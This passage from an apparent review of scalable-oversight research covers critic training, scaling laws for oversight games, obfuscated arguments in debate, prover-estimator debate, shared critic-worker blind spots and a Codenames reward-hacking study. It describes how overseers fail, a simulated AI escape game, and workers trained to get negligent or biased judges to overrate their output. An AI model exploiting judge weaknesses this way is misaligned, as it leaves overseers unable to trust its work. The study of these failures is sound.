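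Jin and colleagues also used the critiques for training. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, then trained the worker to answer as it would have if it had seen the critique. Average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. On IFEval, it rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Filtering requires knowing which revised answers are correct, so the method doesn't yet cover tasks where nobody knows that.

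### How quickly does oversight weaken?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the gap between overseer and overseen. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

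With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each AI's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. In their model, a player below some minimum ability can't play the game, so its rating stays flat. Above that minimum, the rating rises in a straight line until more ability no longer helps.

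How much each side's rating rises with general ability depends on the game. When the overseer had to detect malicious code in a program, the opponent's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the overseer's hardly rose. When the overseer judged a debate, its rating rose with general ability, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat.

Engels and colleagues also asked whether a chain of models would help, with each one overseeing a slightly stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every link succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the links' chances. Suppose overseer and opponent are evenly matched at equal ability, and both gain one rating point for each point of general ability. If the opponent is 400 points stronger, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time. With one intermediate model, each link succeeds 24% of the time, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time. If the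 task gives the overseer a 400-point head start at the same gap, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time and the two-link chain 58%. Intermediate models therefore help only if the task already favors the overseer.

Using the best number of links for each game, the researchers estimated these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
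| Mafia, a party game about identifying a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Detecting malicious code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, which makes the debate figure less impressive. All four figures also extrapolate fitted lines to untested chains. The opponents were instructed to play a role but were not trained against the overseer, and the overseers had no critic trained on their opponents' outputs. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than for predicting how often real oversight would fail.

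A developer can respond by giving the critic advantages other than size. The critic can run the worker's program, as Arbiter did in the programming-contest experiments, look up sources, or require the worker to supply tests. This helps only with flaws that the tools can reveal.

### When the work is wrong but nobody can say where

Suppose an AI model migrates a billing database in 200 steps, and the old and new totals differ by 40 euros. The migration must contain a mistake, but each step looks correct. If the critic is rewarded only for naming a faulty step, it will probably earn nothing, even though it is right that the work is flawed.

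*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a more serious version, called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a small number of false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the error. The problem arose in debates between people about physics questions, so it isn't specific to language models.

A simple example comes from number theory. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, a quick test can prove that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, which are vastly harder to find. A worker might claim that such a number is prime by dividing all the smaller candidate factors into 1,000 ranges and asserting that no range contains a factor.

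The critic can run the quick test, which shows that one or two of the 1,000 assertions are false. To identify a false one, it would have to find a factor. If it picks a range at random, its chance of being right is at most 2 in 1,000. Dividing each range into smaller ones doesn't help, because the critic would still have to pick one at random.

A sound argument can look almost the same to the judge, because it is also long, every step the judge checks is correct, and an opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust this particular flawed argument, because a proof that the quick test works is much easier to check. They did not find such a difference in their physics debates. One honest argument already had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at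 least 99% sure about a single part, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

They concluded that a debate can establish an argument only if it is short enough to check, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't change its conclusion. The doubly efficient protocol described earlier avoids this problem by making the worker write out every step, but that brings back much of the work that debate was meant to save.

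### A reply that doesn't require finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the critic only has to express reasonable doubt:

1. The prover, which corresponds to the worker, divides its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator, which corresponds to the critic, states how probable it considers each subclaim, and how the subclaims depend on each other.
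3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

At the end, the estimator's last probability is compared with the person's judgment. The prover gains the size of the error if it named the right direction and loses that amount if it named the wrong one. Similar comparisons between rounds catch an estimator whose probabilities contradict each other. The stakes increase each round so that an estimator can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later.

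Suppose a claim has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so on average it gains nothing. If all ten subclaims were true and the prover knew it, it would gain 0.1 every time. Under these rules, a prover therefore gains by knowing that its argument is sound, and no longer gains merely because the critic can't find the flaw.

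A truthful prover can count on winning only under two assumptions. It must be able to answer every subclaim it uses, and the argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If no subclaim has more than a chance ε of being wrong, then:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 20%. A proof with 200 essential steps has ρ = 200. Even a 1% chance of error in each step then puts the upper limit on the chance that the proof fails at 200%, which guarantees nothing.

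The rules tend to reject an unstable argument even if it is correct. For oversight, this is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it rules out many useful ones. For mathematical subclaims, the paper suggests proofs that a computer can check.

The bound on the estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and going from five to ten multiplies it by more than 65,000. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure. The guarantee covers average rewards, not each debate. A version from July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem, which had used a faulty definition of stability. The paper contains no experiments, so it remains open whether language models would learn to play this way.

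### When the worker and the critic make the same mistakes

Building the critic and the worker from the same model is convenient and ensures that the critic starts out about as capable as the worker, but the critic may then miss mistakes that come from errors in what the model has learned. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain date function handles time zones, the worker will make that mistake and the critic may approve it. Suppose the worker makes a mistake in 20% of its programs. A critic that misses a random fifth of these mistakes leaves 4% of all programs with an undetected mistake, while a critic that has learned the same falsehoods as the worker could miss nearly all of them.

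Several measurements are consistent with shared blind spots, but each has another possible explanation.

| Measurement | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer lost recall faster on code written by the same underlying model than on human code | The bugs in the model's code may be harder to find |
| Repeated reviews by one model tend to miss the same errors in proofs | The errors may be hard for every model |
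| Models that review two of their own wrong answers seldom find the right one | The questions may be too difficult for the model in either role |

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a model compared two of its earlier answers to a question and then answered again. When exactly one earlier answer was right, Gemma2 9B answered correctly 42.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 55.5%. When both were wrong, the rates fell to 13.6% and 1.1%. The researchers had selected questions that the models often got wrong. The experiment shows that self-review rarely corrects a model that has given two wrong answers, but it doesn't show that shared weights are the reason, because the researchers did not compare these critics with critics from another model family.

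A critic can still be useful when it starts from the same model as the worker, as the grader did in both of Ye and Benton's experiments. Without any expert feedback, the grader produced 8% of the possible improvement in story writing and 39% in writing research plans. A grader trained on an expert's feedback could produce all of it in both tasks. Sharing the worker's starting weights therefore didn't make the original grader's failures permanent, but overcoming them took the expert's judgments.

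A more speculative concern is that the two models come to tolerate the same errors as they train together. A cooperative critic rewarded when the worker's revision looks better might learn to praise changes that the worker finds easy. In *RLAC*, the critic would lose reward by overlooking a flaw that the validator would confirm, which gives it an incentive to report such flaws. The experiments described here don't measure whether the models actually become more tolerant of shared errors.

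A developer can use a critic from another model family, but the two models may still have learned some of the same errors, because different companies train on much of the same public text. Running a program or looking up a source is a more independent check, if someone thinks to do it. Random human audits can also find errors that both models miss.

### When nothing can confirm the flaw

A test can seldom settle whether a research idea is promising or whether a retailer should delay its expansion. Without a reliable validator, there may be nothing to learn from, as in the *RLAC* run with random labels.

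Ye and Benton address "fuzzy" tasks, where an expert can judge the work but no objective test can. The model being trained, called the worker, trains against a cheaper grader. The expert assesses some of the worker's new outputs in detail, and the researchers update the grader before training continues. Qwen3-8B was the worker for writing 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the worker for planning the first experiment of a proposed AI alignment project. Stronger Claude models served as the expert.

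Training directly on the expert's scores raised the stories' ratings by 39 points out of 100. Rewriting the grader's instructions after each round of feedback achieved about 35% of this gain with one-fiftieth as many expert assessments. Training the grader on the feedback achieved about 80% of the gain with as few as one-twentieth as many assessments, or all of it with a third as many. For the research plans, training the grader achieved the full gain with a tenth as many.

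The expert's written reasons mattered more than its scores. A grader that learned only to predict scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of every update. Learning only from the written feedback worked as well as learning from both the feedback and the scores. When Ye and Benton used the feedback to write grading instructions, having the expert assess outputs on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert worked no better than having it assess outputs picked at random.

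These results show that developers can get a lot of training out of a small amount of expert judgment, but they don't show that the judgment is correct. Nobody ran the planned experiments to see whether the highly rated ones taught researchers more. When the model that played the expert scored the same story repeatedly, its scores also typically varied by 4 or 5 points. If human experts misjudge which research is promising, an efficient method will teach the worker to make the same mistakes.

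Good judgment can also be hard to put into words. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, give the example of a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in a text. It may know the right word from many statistical patterns that it can't describe. If another word is easier to defend, training the model to win debates could favor the worse answer. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about human experts, who are often justifiably confident in an answer but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. A critic that demands explicit reasons could therefore penalize a model for good research judgment that it can't explain.

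### Are critiques of critiques easier to judge?

Wen and colleagues suggest that people who can't judge a piece of work may still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. For example, the first critique might be that the retailer's paper ignores its main supplier, and the second that another supplier already delivers to the new country. A person can look up whether the other supplier delivers there, but must still judge whether it is good enough to justify the expansion.

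In the main experiment, 32 people with bachelor's degrees answered sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, they answered directly. At the second, they wrote a critique comparing two other people's answers and gave their own answer. At the third, they also read two of these critiques. Accuracy in school mathematics rose from 66.3% at the first level to 82.5% at the second and 90.6% at the third. A fourth level, which added another round of critique, raised it to 93.8%.

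People at the higher levels benefit from more work by others, so Wen and colleagues also compared the methods at equal total effort. The table shows each method's accuracy when it uses about as much effort as five direct answers.

| Questions | Vote among direct answers | Vote among critiques | One critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
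| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Reasoning about figures | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil-service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Critiques of critiques never did worse than a vote among ordinary critiques, but their largest advantage was four percentage points, or fewer than three questions. Most of the improvement over direct answers came from the first level of critique.

People then assessed the work of AI models on questions that the models answered better than people did. On difficult mathematics, people alone scored 43.8% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People who read the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%. With another level of critique, accuracy fell to 65.6%. In English, people's scores at these three levels were 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%, so an extra level did not always help. When models also did the reviewing, their critiques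 were usually no more accurate than their original answers.

This is modest evidence that critiques let people supervise a model that outperforms them. But the researchers excluded questions that the model always got wrong, where its critiques would be most likely to mislead a reader. Every question also had an answer key, unlike the business strategies and product designs that Wen and colleagues cite as reasons for needing such methods.

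### When the judge has a bias that training exploits

Random mistakes by a judge slow training, but consistent ones can change what the worker learns. If a judge always underestimates one kind of flaw, the worker can drift toward producing it, much as it drifts toward flaws that a static critic misses. Continuing to train the critic doesn't remove the judge's bias.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tests this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The worker, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A guesser then picks words, starting with the one most similar to the clue, until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picked.

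The researchers programmed judges with specific weaknesses. A negligent judge never looks at two of the four bad words, while a biased judge looks at all four but underestimates how similar two of them are to the clue. The judges worked under three arrangements. In the first, the judge estimates the score without help. In the second, the worker lists its target words. In the third, the worker lists its targets and a critic, trained alongside it, names bad words that the guesser would pick first. The judge then decides whether any of the critic's objections is valid.

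The researchers also ran a stress test, in which the worker earned extra reward if the judge overrated its clues. Each cell gives the true score after normal training, then after the stress test.

| Judge | Judge alone | Worker lists targets | Worker lists targets, critic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
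| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

The danger is clearest when a judge works alone. In the stress test, the negligent judge credited the worker with 4.00 words when the true score was 1.73, and the biased judge credited it with 3.94 when the true score was 1.46.

The critic fully made up for negligence but not for bias. Suppose the clue is "water", the target is "ocean" and "river" is a bad word. A negligent judge might never consider "river", but it can compare the two words correctly once the critic mentions it. The biased judge gets the same objection and still underestimates "river". With a critic, the negligent judge's decisions were right 91% of the time in both kinds of training, while the biased judge's were right only 72% of the time, or 65% in the stress test.

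The biased judge did better in the stress test with a critic (2.40) than alone (1.46). But listing the targets without a critic gave almost the same result (2.38), so the improvement can't be credited to the critic. With a judge that had no weakness, the arrangement with a critic gave a lower true score than the judge alone, even after twice as many training steps. The arrangement did reduce the judge's work from about nine comparisons per clue to just over two.

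The success with negligence comes partly from the design, since a judge with a critic no longer has to search for bad words. Objections are also unusually easy to settle in the game, because each one is about how similar two words are. Outside the game, a human judge may have to weigh a convincing but mistaken objection to good work.

Several judges can offset each other's biases if those biases differ. If three judges are each wrong in 20% of cases, independently of each other, their majority is wrong in about 10%. If they all have the same bias, the majority is still wrong in 20%, and training can push the worker toward those cases. The Codenames researchers therefore recommend studying how people's final judgments are biased. If developers know what a judge tends to underestimate, they can correct for it or give that part of the decision to someone else.

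### Did the critic find the real error?

A critic can score well despite some of these failures, because it can reach the right verdict by pointing to a flaw that doesn't exist. Recchia and colleagues argue that such a critic deserves less confidence on new tasks, and that most research on scalable oversight checks only whether the judge's verdict is right.

*FindTheFlaws* provides five collections of questions with long answers, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or marked its errors. Some of the errors are mistakes that models made naturally. For others, the researchers asked a model to introduce an error, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote the result.

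Suppose experts have marked the error in each of 100 flawed answers, and a critic rejects 80 of the answers but names the marked error in only 50. Its recall is 80% if every rejection counts, and 50% if a rejection counts only when it names the marked error. The other 30 rejections need checking, because the critic may have found a genuine flaw that the experts missed.

The marked errors can also help explain why a method gets worse on harder questions. Judges may find the arguments harder to follow, or the debaters may be relying more on false claims. The second problem is worse because training could reinforce it, but it's impossible to tell which problem is occurring from the judges' accuracy alone.

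For some tasks in the collection, experts still outperformed the best models tested in 2025. Those tasks allow a realistic trial in which experts know the truth and a weaker judge has to rely on the critic. But the collection focuses on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong, so it can't show how well a critic detects omissions, such as the missing supplier in the strategy paper. A fixed collection also can't show whether an online critic is keeping up with its worker. Checking that would require experts to mark errors in the worker's new outputs.
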